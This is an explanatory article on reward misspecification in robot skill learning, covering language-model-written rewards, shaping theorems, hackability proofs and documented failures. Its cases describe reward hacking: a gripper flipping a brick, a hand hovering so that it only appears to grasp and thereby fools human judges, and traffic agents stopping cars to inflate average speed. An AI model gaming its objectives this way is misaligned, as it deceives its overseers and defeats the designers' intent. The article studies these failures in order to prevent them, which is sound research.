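# Reward misspecification in robot skill learning and its detection by a language model judge

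## How a robot learns a skill from a reward

Reinforcement learning trains machines by trial and error. A machine attempts a task, a formula called a reward function scores the attempt, and a training algorithm changes the machine's behaviour so that later attempts score higher. Robots have learned this way to walk over uneven ground and to turn objects in a many-fingered hand. People write reward functions, and increasingly language models do too.

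A reward function does not always match what its designer wants. The mismatch is called reward misspecification when it changes which behaviour scores best. A robot trained on a misspecified reward can learn reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well on the reward but poorly on what the designer wanted.

Most of this can happen in a task as simple as opening a drawer. A robot arm with a gripper, usually in a simulator, has to reach the handle, grasp it and pull.

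### Policies, rollouts and returns

A policy is the learned rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does. For the drawer, the observations might include the angles of the arm's joints, the distance from gripper to handle and the position of the drawer. The action is a small movement of the gripper. A rollout, or trajectory, is one recorded attempt by a policy. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) let each rollout run for 100 or 200 steps on ManiSkill2, a simulated benchmark that includes a drawer task.

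At every step the reward function turns the current situation into a number, and the sum of these numbers over a rollout is the return. Zeng, Mu and Shao (2024), in *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment*, write the quantity that training tries to maximise as

$$J(\pi; R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $R$ the reward function, $s_t$ the state of the robot and drawer at step $t$, and $T$ the number of steps. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many rollouts, which differ because starting positions vary and the policy picks its actions partly at random.

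A new policy moves the arm more or less aimlessly. The training algorithm collects rollouts, makes the actions that led to higher returns more likely, and repeats the cycle hundreds or thousands of times. Xie and colleagues needed between half an hour and ten hours to train a policy on a ManiSkill2 task, so testing even one reward function can take hours. The algorithm's only information about what the designer wants is the numbers that the reward function produces.

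### A reward as a weighted sum

A common form for the reward function is a weighted sum of features:

$$R(s) = w_1 f_1(s) + w_2 f_2(s) + \dots + w_n f_n(s)$$

Each feature $f$ is a measured quantity, such as the distance from gripper to handle, and each weight $w$ sets how much that quantity counts. Zeng and colleagues print a reward of this kind for a drawer task, written by the language model GPT-4. Its seven terms cover closeness to the handle, contact with it, how near the drawer is to its goal position, and penalties for colliding, for failing to touch the handle and for straying more than 15 centimetres from it. Six of the weights start at 1 and the last at 0.1. Two terms, named "alignment" and "approach" in the code, compute the same distance to the handle. The code therefore counts that distance twice and, despite the name "alignment", never measures whether the gripper points the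 right way.

### Five things that can differ

Discussions of reward design often run together several things that a drawer task keeps apart.

| | What it is | For the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Intended objective | What the designer wants, including requirements nobody wrote down | The drawer fully open, pulled by its handle, with nothing damaged |
| Task description | The sentence that states the task to the language model | "Open the drawer" |
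| Reward function | The program that scores behaviour during training | A weighted sum of reaching, gripping and pulling terms |
| Success check | A separate test, usually code that reads the simulator's state | Has the drawer moved past a set position? |
| Judge's opinion | A ranking or score from a person or model that examines rollouts | This attempt is better than that one |

Published experiments contain many mismatches between the instruction, the intended behaviour and the check for success. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) gave a simulated hand the instruction "Open the drawer" but expected it to pull the drawer fully open. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) described a simulated cabinet task as "To open the cabinet door", and their success check is a line of code that tests whether the cabinet's position exceeds 0.39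 in the simulator's units. Zeng and colleagues used the same cabinet task and described it as opening a drawer "as much as possible". Neither description mentions the threshold, and the check doesn't test how the robot passed it. Xie and colleagues avoided one of these mismatches by writing into the instruction that the task is finished when the drawer's position is larger than a target value.

This kind of mismatch is still common. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that language models write for robots, cites an analysis of failed attempts by one such system. In about a quarter of the failures, the success check contradicted the instruction or included a condition that the instruction didn't mention.

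Researchers nonetheless tend to treat the success check as the truth, because they need something to measure against. Ma and colleagues define reward design as the search for the reward whose trained policy scores highest on this check, which they call a fitness function, $F$. They later concede that this metric "may not fully align with human intent". Many benchmarks also come with a reference reward, which some papers call the oracle reward. A designer writes it by hand for the task, so it too is one person's attempt to capture the intended objective.

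The judge may be a person who watches a video of the attempt, a vision-language model given frames from that video, or a language model given a few numbers that summarise the attempt.

### Where an error can enter

The clearest case is a reward whose terms have the wrong weights. Zeng and colleagues found that when the reward for reaching was high and the reward for pulling was relatively low, the policy learned to keep the robot's hand on the handle rather than pull it, because a clumsy pull could easily break contact and lower the return.

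Suppose that at each step the reward gives 1 point for contact with the handle, plus $w$ points per metre the drawer is open, minus 1 point per metre between gripper and handle. Two rollouts of 100 steps both touch the handle at step 20. In the first, the hand stays there and the drawer stays shut, which earns 80 points over the remaining steps. In the second, the robot pulls steadily for 30 steps and opens the drawer by 20 centimetres. Then the grip slips, and the hand hangs 10 centimetres from the handle until the end while the drawer stays open. The second rollout earns 30 points for contact, loses 5 for distance and gains $13w$ for the opening, or $25 + 13w$ in all. With $w = 1$ it scores 38, less than half the score for resting on the handle. It scores higher than the first rollout only when $w$ exceeds about 4.2.

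A missing feature is a different fault, because adjusting the existing weights cannot repair it. Yu and colleagues asked a language model to write rewards for a drawer task directly, without first describing the motion in words. The model often rewarded an open drawer but omitted any term for bringing the hand to the handle, which makes the skill hard to learn. Other omissions leave the skill easy to learn but let a bad version of it score as well as a good one. Xie and colleagues give the example of a robot that opens a cabinet by pulling on the edge of the door instead of the handle, which risks damaging the furniture and the robot. If no feature records where the gripper pulls, the reward does not distinguish between the two methods.

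The task description can also be wrong, or the model can interpret it differently than people do. People take "open the cabinet drawer" to mean that further is better, but Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4 treated the drawer as either open or not. When asked to rank three attempts in which the drawer had moved, GPT-4 put the least open one first (a position of 0.0088) and the most open one last (0.0651), because the gripper was closest to the drawer and best aligned with it in the least open attempt. Adding "as much as possible" to the description helped remove the ambiguity. Zeng and colleagues warn that such ambiguities can be hard for people to notice.

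### Why success alone is a poor teacher

The success check can itself serve as the reward, returning 1 if the drawer is open and 0 if it is not. It has no weights to get wrong, but an untrained policy almost never opens a drawer by chance, because it would have to reach the handle, close the gripper and pull a long way. When every rollout returns zero, the training algorithm has no basis for reinforcing one movement over another. Even when the policy succeeds, the reward arrives after many steps and does not show which of them mattered. Researchers call such rewards sparse and delayed.

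Designers add rewards for intermediate progress, a practice called reward shaping. For Xie and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote a staged reward for opening a drawer after seeing an example from another task. The reward adds 2 points once the gripper is near the handle and 8 more once the drawer reaches its target position, along with smaller continuous terms for distance and movement. A policy can therefore earn part of the reward long before it opens the drawer.

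*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program and the University of Edinburgh, describes a trade-off between rewards that match the intention but are too sparse to learn from and rewards that are easy to learn from but pull behaviour away from the intention. Each term added to shape a reward is also another chance to make a mistake. A second drawer reward from Xie and colleagues, which GPT-4 wrote without an example, has weights of 0.4 for closeness to the handle, 0.4 for the drawer's position and 0.2 for avoiding large movements. It then adds a full point for every step in which the handle is still. The bonus was presumably meant for a drawer that has come to rest open, but a closed, untouched drawer also earns it. Opening the drawer by 40 centimetres would add only 0.16 points per step. The expert-written reward for the similar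 task of opening a cabinet door rewards steadiness only in the final stage.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Choosing weights directly is difficult, for people and for language models. An alternative is to show a judge pairs of rollouts, ask which is better, and work backwards to weights that would explain the answers. This needs a model of how a judge's answers depend on the reward. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the form that Zeng and colleagues use, the probability that a judge prefers rollout $i$ to rollout $j$ is

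$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the return of rollout $\tau$. In words: raise $e$ to the power of each rollout's return, scaled by $\beta$, and the chance that a rollout wins is its share of the total. Only the difference between the two returns matters. Equal returns give even odds, and the odds lengthen as the gap grows. The number $\beta$ sets how reliable the judge is. At zero the judge picks at random, and as it rises the judge more and more consistently picks the rollout with the higher return.

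In the made-up drawer example, suppose a judge prefers the clumsy pull to the hand resting on the handle, and let $\beta$ be 0.05. With a pulling weight of 1, the returns are 38 for the pull and 80 for the resting hand, and the model gives the judge's answer a probability of about 11 percent. With a pulling weight of 10, the returns are 155 and 80, and the probability is about 98 percent. Fitting the reward to the judge's answer therefore raises the pulling weight. With only one comparison, the weight would rise without limit, since every increase makes the answer a little more probable. In practice, many comparisons favor different weights, and Zeng and colleagues also keep each parameter within a fixed range.

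The model allows for mistakes, so a judge that sometimes misranks two similar rollouts does little harm if most of its answers are right. This is one reason Zeng and colleagues chose it for language model judges, which they found often misrank attempts that differ only slightly in their numbers. But the model treats mistakes as random, so if a judge makes the same mistake every time, the fitted weights will reproduce it.

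### How language models came to write rewards

Three systems published within a few months of each other in 2023 established the practice of having a language model write the reward. All three used GPT-4.

In the first, Language to Rewards, Yu and colleagues at Google DeepMind split the work between two calls to the model. The first call fills in a template that describes the motion in plain English, such as that the palm should move close to the drawer handle and the drawer should be open. The second call turns this description into code, using a short list of ready-made reward terms. The model chooses targets for those terms and can switch them off. A planner then searches for actions that score well, carries out the first of them and plans again at the next step, so no policy is trained. Because this happens in real time, a person can watch the robot and correct it in words. The system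 solved 90 percent of 17 tasks, against 50 percent for a baseline in which the model could only call pre-programmed movements.

Text2Reward dropped the fixed list of terms and let GPT-4 write any reward program, given the instruction and a compact description of the robot and its surroundings, laid out like Python code. Running the code and returning the error messages to the model cut the share of faulty programs from 10 percent to nearly zero. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained on these rewards by reinforcement learning did about as well as those trained on expert-written rewards, or better. A user could then watch videos of the robot and comment, and the model would revise the reward. A comment such as "use the door handles" adds a requirement that the original instruction left out.

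In Eureka, Ma and colleagues at Nvidia and several universities automated the revision with GPT-4. They gave the model the task description and the parts of the simulator's source code that define what the robot can observe. The model proposed 16 reward functions at a time, and the team trained a policy with each one and scored it with the success check. They then returned the best reward to the model with a summary of how each of its components had changed during training. In the prompt, they advised the model to rescale, rewrite or remove any component that hardly changed, and to rewrite the whole reward if success stayed near zero. Each search had five rounds, and the team ran five searches per task. The final rewards beat those of human experts on 83 percent of 29 tasks. When the team withheld the component summaries and reported only the success score, the average normalised score on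 one of the two benchmarks fell by 28.6 percent.

Eureka uses the success check to pick the winner in every round, so its rewards can match the designer's intention only as well as that check does. Ma and colleagues explored this with a simulated humanoid that had to run as fast as possible. In one version, they replaced the automatic summary with a person's written comments on the robot's gait. The resulting robot ran a little slower, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it.

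By October 2026 the loop of proposing, training and revising had become standard, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* brings 14 published methods into a single framework. Rewards from the same round can produce very different policies. In one run of Eureka on a button-pressing task, all eight candidate programs ran without errors, but the best produced a policy that succeeded 89 percent of the time and the worst produced one that never succeeded. Extra rounds bring diminishing gains, probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums and later revisions mainly adjust the weights. Zeng and colleagues' self-alignment method has the language model propose the reward terms once, then adjusts the numbers in them based mainly on the model's ranking of rollouts.

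## Mathematical results on optimising an imperfect reward

Adding a shaping term to a reward can speed up learning, but it can also change which behaviour earns the most reward. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of shaping term that never changes this. Their theorem assumes the original reward is correct. Later theorems cover rewards that are wrong, either because someone chose poor weights or because a model learned the reward from limited data.

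These theorems describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. Most also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

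Suppose a gripper starts 30 centimetres from a drawer handle and moves 10 centimetres per step. Once it reaches the handle, it needs seven more steps to pull the drawer open. The original reward is 10 points for opening the drawer. The attempt ends when the drawer opens or after 100 steps, whichever comes first. To guide the robot, the designer adds 1 point for each step that brings the gripper closer to the handle, but subtracts nothing for steps that move it away.

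A robot that goes straight to the handle and pulls earns 13 points, 3 for the approach and 10 for opening the drawer. A robot that rocks forward and back for the whole attempt approaches the handle 50 times and earns 50 points. The highest score, 58, comes from rocking for 90 steps and opening the drawer in the last ten, and a success check would pass that attempt.

Ng and colleagues' solution is to assign each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and to pay only for changes in it. The bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

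$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose for now that $\gamma = 1$ and that the potential is −1 for every 10 centimetres between gripper and handle. The gripper starts 30 centimetres away, so the potential is −3 at the start and 0 at the handle. Moving 10 centimetres closer earns 1 point, and moving 10 centimetres away loses 1. The end of the attempt also counts as a state, with a potential of 0, so a robot that runs out of time 30 centimetres away gets a final 3 points. Every attempt therefore gains 3 points in total, whatever the robot does.

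| Behaviour | Original reward | With the one-way bonus | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the drawer directly | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Rocks for 100 steps | 0 | 50 | 3 |
| Rocks for 90 steps, then opens the drawer | 10 | 58 | 13 |

The potential-based bonus keeps the original ranking, including the tie between opening the drawer early and late. Without the final bonus term, a robot whose time ran out beside the handle would finish 3 points ahead of one that ended where it began, a difference absent from the original reward.

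In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) quotes an experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

When $\gamma$ is below 1, the factor in front of $\Phi(s')$ is essential. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the reward were the plain difference in potential, a step forward would earn 1 point and the step back would lose 1 point, discounted to 0.9. Each cycle would earn 0.1, while standing still would earn nothing. Under the correct formula, two steps of rocking from the starting position earn 0.57 points, the same as two steps of standing still.

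The proof is short. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the most that a robot can expect to earn after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, and adding and subtracting $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the expectation, gives

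$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\right]$$

This is the Bellman equation for the task with the bonus added. The bonus therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action does not change. As Klassen notes, the same shift applies to the value of any policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

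Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains in another way why the bonus is harmless. For several common algorithms, a learner that receives the bonus makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but starts with the potential as its initial estimate of value. The potential is therefore a first guess that experience can correct. The ideal guess is the true value of each state, and a bad one can slow learning.

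The theorem holds for finite sets of states and actions. Without discounting, it also requires that every attempt eventually ends. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that for any bonus without this form, there is some task whose best policy it changes. Many hand-written and machine-written rewards contain such bonuses, because they give points at every step for being near the handle instead of for getting nearer. In the made-up drawer example, 1 point per step of contact made resting a hand on the handle worth 80 points. A potential-based version would give 1 point at first touch and subtract it on release.

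Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward even when that reward is wrong. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a simulated cleaner on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. The reward came from a sensor that counted the cells that did not look dirty, so covering dirt with a rug earned as much reward as removing it. Osei used potential-based shaping to guide the agent towards the dirt. The trained agent scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor's count and carried no dirt to the bin. Osei tested only one layout, but the shaping theorem gives no reason to expect a better result on another.

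### Pairs of rewards that can disagree

When the reward itself may be wrong, it helps to compare two rewards: the one that training uses, often called the proxy, and a true reward that expresses the intended objective exactly. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when the first is unsafe to optimise in place of the second. Two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

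$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the return on one reward and lowers it on the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and no improvement on the proxy can reduce the true return.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and ignores the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that ignores differences in the rooms' importance can also be hackable or unhackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable.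 If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, even though the kitchen is worth more than the other two combined.

These safe proxies exist because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, which leaves only eight policies. Most learning algorithms also consider policies that choose actions at random with adjustable probabilities, and safe proxies are much rarer there. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set of policies contains an open set, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all the policies identically or one gives every policy the same return. A set of policies is open if all the action probabilities of any policy in it can shift slightly in any direction and the resulting policy is still in the set. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, but nothing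 about how the environment behaves.

The reason is that expected return is linear in what the robot does. Let $F^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The return is then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$$

If two linear functions do not increase in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. Suppose a robot divides its time between holding the handle, pulling it and doing nothing useful. The proxy gives holding and pulling a weight of 1 each, while the true reward gives holding a weight of 1 and pulling a weight of 2. A policy that spends 30 percent of its time holding and 30 percent pulling scores 0.6 on the proxy and 0.9 on the true reward. A policy that spends 60 percent of its time holding and 10 percent pulling scores 0.7 on the proxy and 0.8 on the true reward. Switching from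 the first policy to the second raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so the pair is hackable even though both rewards give positive weight to both activities.

In this example, only a proxy that gives pulling exactly twice the weight of holding avoids every reversal, but getting close still helps. If the proxy weighted pulling 1.9 times as much as holding, a reversal would occur only if the robot gained between 1.9 and 2 minutes of holding for each minute of pulling it gave up, and the true loss would be very small. The definition of hackability treats this case the same as a disastrous one. Any method that tunes weights, as self-alignment does, can therefore make reversals small and rare but can hardly ever eliminate them.

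The theorem still applies if poor policies are excluded on the grounds that a good learning algorithm would not settle on them. The set of policies whose proxy score is within any fixed distance of the best also contains an open set, as does the set of nearly deterministic policies.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, reaches the same conclusion from the slopes of the two returns and extends it to simulators. Even with a perfect reward, a robot that trains in a simulator optimises a different return from the one it would earn in reality. The paper considers any set of policies that contains an open set. It proves that the returns under two models of the environment's dynamics must put some pair of these policies in opposite order, unless both returns rank all the policies alike or one return is the same for every policy. The paper also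 bounds the size of a reversal for a given simulator error. In a simplified form, this bound grows with the square of the planning horizon, so planning 100 steps ahead instead of 10 makes it 100 times larger.

Skalse and colleagues found a more encouraging result for finite sets of policies. Given almost any such set and any reward, there is a different, non-constant reward that is unhackable with respect to the original. They find it by gradually changing the original reward until two policies tie, just before their order would flip. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a small gap in this theorem, which fails if the policies' visit counts all lie on a single line. The theorem guarantees that an unhackable proxy exists, but not that the proxy a designer has written is unhackable.

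Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts a policy with a low proxy score and a high true score as evidence of hackability, although a robot optimising the proxy is unlikely to find that policy. They also stress that a hackable pair need not lead to hacking in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two policies, the best one for the current reward and a trusted reference policy. This gives a more practical test of whether optimising the current reward produces a policy worse than the reference.

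### Low training error and a poor policy

Hackability concerns rewards that differ in any way. Lukas Fluri and colleagues, in work presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2025, showed that even a small error in a reward learned from data can be harmful. As Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *CRITICHACK*, a reward model can predict well and still produce high regret once a policy optimises it.

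A natural way to measure the error of a learned reward $\hat{R}$ is its average distance from the true reward $R$ on the training data $D$, as a share of the true reward's range:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim D}\,\big|\hat{R}(\tau) - R(\tau)\big|}{\max R - \min R}$$

Regret measures how much a policy loses compared with the best one. Fluri and colleagues use a normalised version, which Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) restate in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*:

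$$\text{regret}(\pi) = \frac{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{worst}})}$$

Here $J$ is the true expected return, $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\pi_{\text{worst}}$ is the worst. Regret ranges from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

The error is an average over the training data, while regret depends on what the policy does after training. Suppose the data for a drawer task contain three kinds of rollout:

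| Behaviour | Share of training data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the handle | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Opens the drawer by its handle | 39% | 1 | 1 |
| Wrenches the edge and breaks the drawer | 1% | 0 | 1.1 |

The learned reward is exactly right on 99 percent of the data, and its error is 0.01 × 1.1, or 1.1 percent. It also correctly orders about 96 percent of the pairs of rollouts that show two different behaviours. But the policy that maximises it breaks the drawer every time and has a regret of 1. If only one rollout in 10,000 had shown a broken drawer, the error would have been 0.011 percent and the regret would still have been 1.

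With the shares in the table, an error below 1 percent would have prevented this. The learned reward can rank wrenching first only if it overrates wrenching by at least a full point or underrates the much more common handle pull, and either mistake adds at least 1 percent to the error. How small the error must be therefore depends on how well the data cover the behaviours a policy might adopt. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) shows that, with a limited coverage budget, no learning method can avoid this dependence on every problem.

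*STARC* (2023) introduces an alternative family of distances between rewards. These distances are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically, and they bound worst-case regret from above and below, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. But calculating the distance from a learned reward to the true one requires knowing the true reward, which is unknown when a reward has to be learned.

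Luo and colleagues found a similar gap between accuracy and outcome with a real reward model. A robot had to open the middle drawer, and a model called Robometer scored its attempts from camera images. In random pairs of one success and one failure from the starting policy's attempts, Robometer scored the success higher 85 percent of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, this fell to 54 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Such failures made up only about a sixth of all failures, so they hardly affected the overall figure.

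Training on Robometer's scores then raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When Luo and colleagues trained on the simulator's own record of task completion instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which was within the margin of error. The average did not reveal Robometer's weakness, even though it involved a behaviour that the starting policy already showed in 14 percent of its attempts.

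### How often, and how badly

None of these theorems gives the probability that a robot will find a bad policy during training. Hackability means only that a reversal exists, and the broken drawer example shows what happens when training finds the policy that maximises the learned reward. Real training starts from a particular policy and stops after a limited time.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) studies how much reward errors matter for policy gradient methods, which make a policy more likely to choose whatever scores above average. Its theory concerns language models that choose a whole answer at once, but the same arithmetic applies to a robot that chooses among whole behaviours. In the simplest case, the pull towards a behaviour equals its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. Errors in the reward for very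 unlikely behaviours therefore have little effect unless training runs long enough. The wrenching policy could stay undiscovered, or take over late in training.

Some reward errors even help learning. Suppose a policy rests its hand on the handle 30 percent of the time, for a reward of 0.5, and opens the drawer 1 percent of the time, for a reward of 1. Everything else earns 0, so the average reward is 0.16. The pull of training towards a behaviour is its probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average. This is 0.3 × 0.34, or about 0.10, for resting and 0.01 × 0.84, or about 0.008, for opening. Training therefore favours resting at first, and Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stall near such mediocre behaviour for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward for resting is wrongly set to 0, the pull towards resting becomes slightly negative and the pull towards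 opening grows a little. For the same reason, giving credit for partial success can slow learning when partial success is much more common than full success.

Ranking accuracy also doesn't fully predict how well a reward model will train a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a more accurate reward model can lead to much slower improvement than a less accurate one if the more accurate model gives nearly the same score to everything the starting policy produces. Even a reward that ranks every attempt correctly can provide almost nothing to learn from when the scores barely differ.

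Regret is also a poor measure of harm. Marklund and colleagues point out that comparing a policy with the best possible one does not show whether it does more good than harm, and they propose comparing it with the outcome of not deploying the system. Suppose opening a drawer is worth 1 point, leaving it alone 0, cracking its front −5, and the worst damage the robot could do −100. A robot that cracks the front every time has a normalised regret of only 6 percent, yet the owner would be better off without it.

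Skalse and colleagues conclude from their theorems that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They therefore recommend using these rewards to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

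## Cases and experiments with rewards written or taught by people

The theorems don't show how often training produces a bad policy. Evidence on this comes from failures that robotics researchers have reported and from their experiments with deliberately wrong rewards. Most of this work predates the use of language models to generate rewards.

### The flipped brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm with a three-fingered gripper to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. A reward for the finished stack alone was too sparse to learn from, so the DeepMind team added rewards for intermediate stages. In the published version, the arm earns 0.125 points per step when its fingers are close to the first brick, 0.25 when that brick is at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 when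 it sits on the other brick. According to a note beside the second reward, the brick can only be that high if the arm is holding it.

While the team was still designing these rewards, the arm learned to flip the brick over instead of lifting it. Popov and colleagues traced this to a grasping reward that used "the wrong reference point on the brick". *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) identifies that point as the brick's underside. If the brick stays upright, its underside rises only when the brick is lifted. Flipping the brick also raises the underside, and is much easier than gripping and lifting.

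If the early rewards had the same values as the published ones, a finished stack would still have given four times as much reward per step as a flipped brick. The robot would then have found flipping easily and had trouble moving on from it to the higher-scoring stack.

Popov and colleagues report two other failures from the same project. In one, the arm learned a grip that made stacking impossible. In the other, it held on to the brick and never stacked it, because the reward for grasping stopped before the reward for stacking began. The finished policies stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials. The team also found that the arm could learn from the reward for the finished stack alone, without intermediate rewards, if some attempts started partway through a successful one.

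A single case like this proves that ordinary training can find such a loophole, and it often shows which line of code is faulty. It doesn't show how common the problem is. Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples by 2020, but people collect striking failures, and nobody counted the rewards that worked.

### The hand that seemed to grasp

In the brick case, the designers wrote the faulty measurement themselves. Christiano, Leike and colleagues avoided writing a reward in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A person watched two clips of a robot, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network learned a reward from these choices using the Bradley-Terry model, and a policy trained on that reward while the person kept judging new clips. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training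 on the benchmark's own rewards.

OpenAI's post on the same research, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a simulated robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. A reward that staff spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip.

The post also describes a failure in which a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The judges preferred clips that looked like grasping, so the network learned to reward that appearance and the robot learned to produce it. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth. The post doesn't report how often the hand did this or how many judges it fooled.

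Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that a judge answers at random 10 percent of the time. But mistaking the false grasp for a real one is not a random error, since anyone watching through the same camera is likely to make it.

### Stronger agents and wrong rewards

Krakovna and colleagues argued that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, so accurate rewards matter more as algorithms improve. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this idea in four simulations, none of which involved a robot arm: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. For each simulation, they chose a true reward and wrote one or more altered versions of it, nine in all. They trained agents on the altered rewards and scored them on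 the true ones. They varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation.

| Fault in the altered reward | Examples | Cases where the true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong or missing quantity | Average speed in place of commuting time; no political cost for COVID-19 restrictions | 3 of 4 |
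| Measured in too small an area | Speed recorded only near a junction | 1 of 1 |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size. Nine cases are too few to compare the faults reliably, but in this set wrong reward weights did less damage than wrong measurements. This difference matters for self-alignment because it only adjusts the reward weights.

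One of the sudden drops happened where cars from a slip road merge onto a motorway. The true reward favoured short commuting times, and the altered one favoured a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge the cars they controlled, which slowed the motorway traffic a little. Larger networks kept those cars stopped on the slip road.

A made-up example shows how stopping some cars can raise a reward based on average speed. Suppose 18 cars on the motorway and 2 on the slip road all travel at 20 metres per second while merging. If the two cars on the slip road stop and the other 18 speed up to 25, the average rises from 20 to 22.5, even though two drivers never arrive.

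The two rewards were negatively correlated across the agents' attempts in this simulation. In most of the other simulations, they were strongly positively correlated, but the agents still exploited the difference between them.

More capable agents did not always do worse. One altered reward for Riverraid encouraged the agent to survive while shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks flew better under this reward, survived longer and scored more points in the game, although some agents exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level. Another Riverraid reward, which penalised jerky movement too lightly, appears among the four harmless cases, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

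The results also depend on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the insulin simulation, the altered reward minimised the patient's health risk and the true reward minimised the cost of treatment. The policy that counted as misaligned under this choice gave safer but more expensive care.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted one. Every detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five test sets.

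### Experts at work

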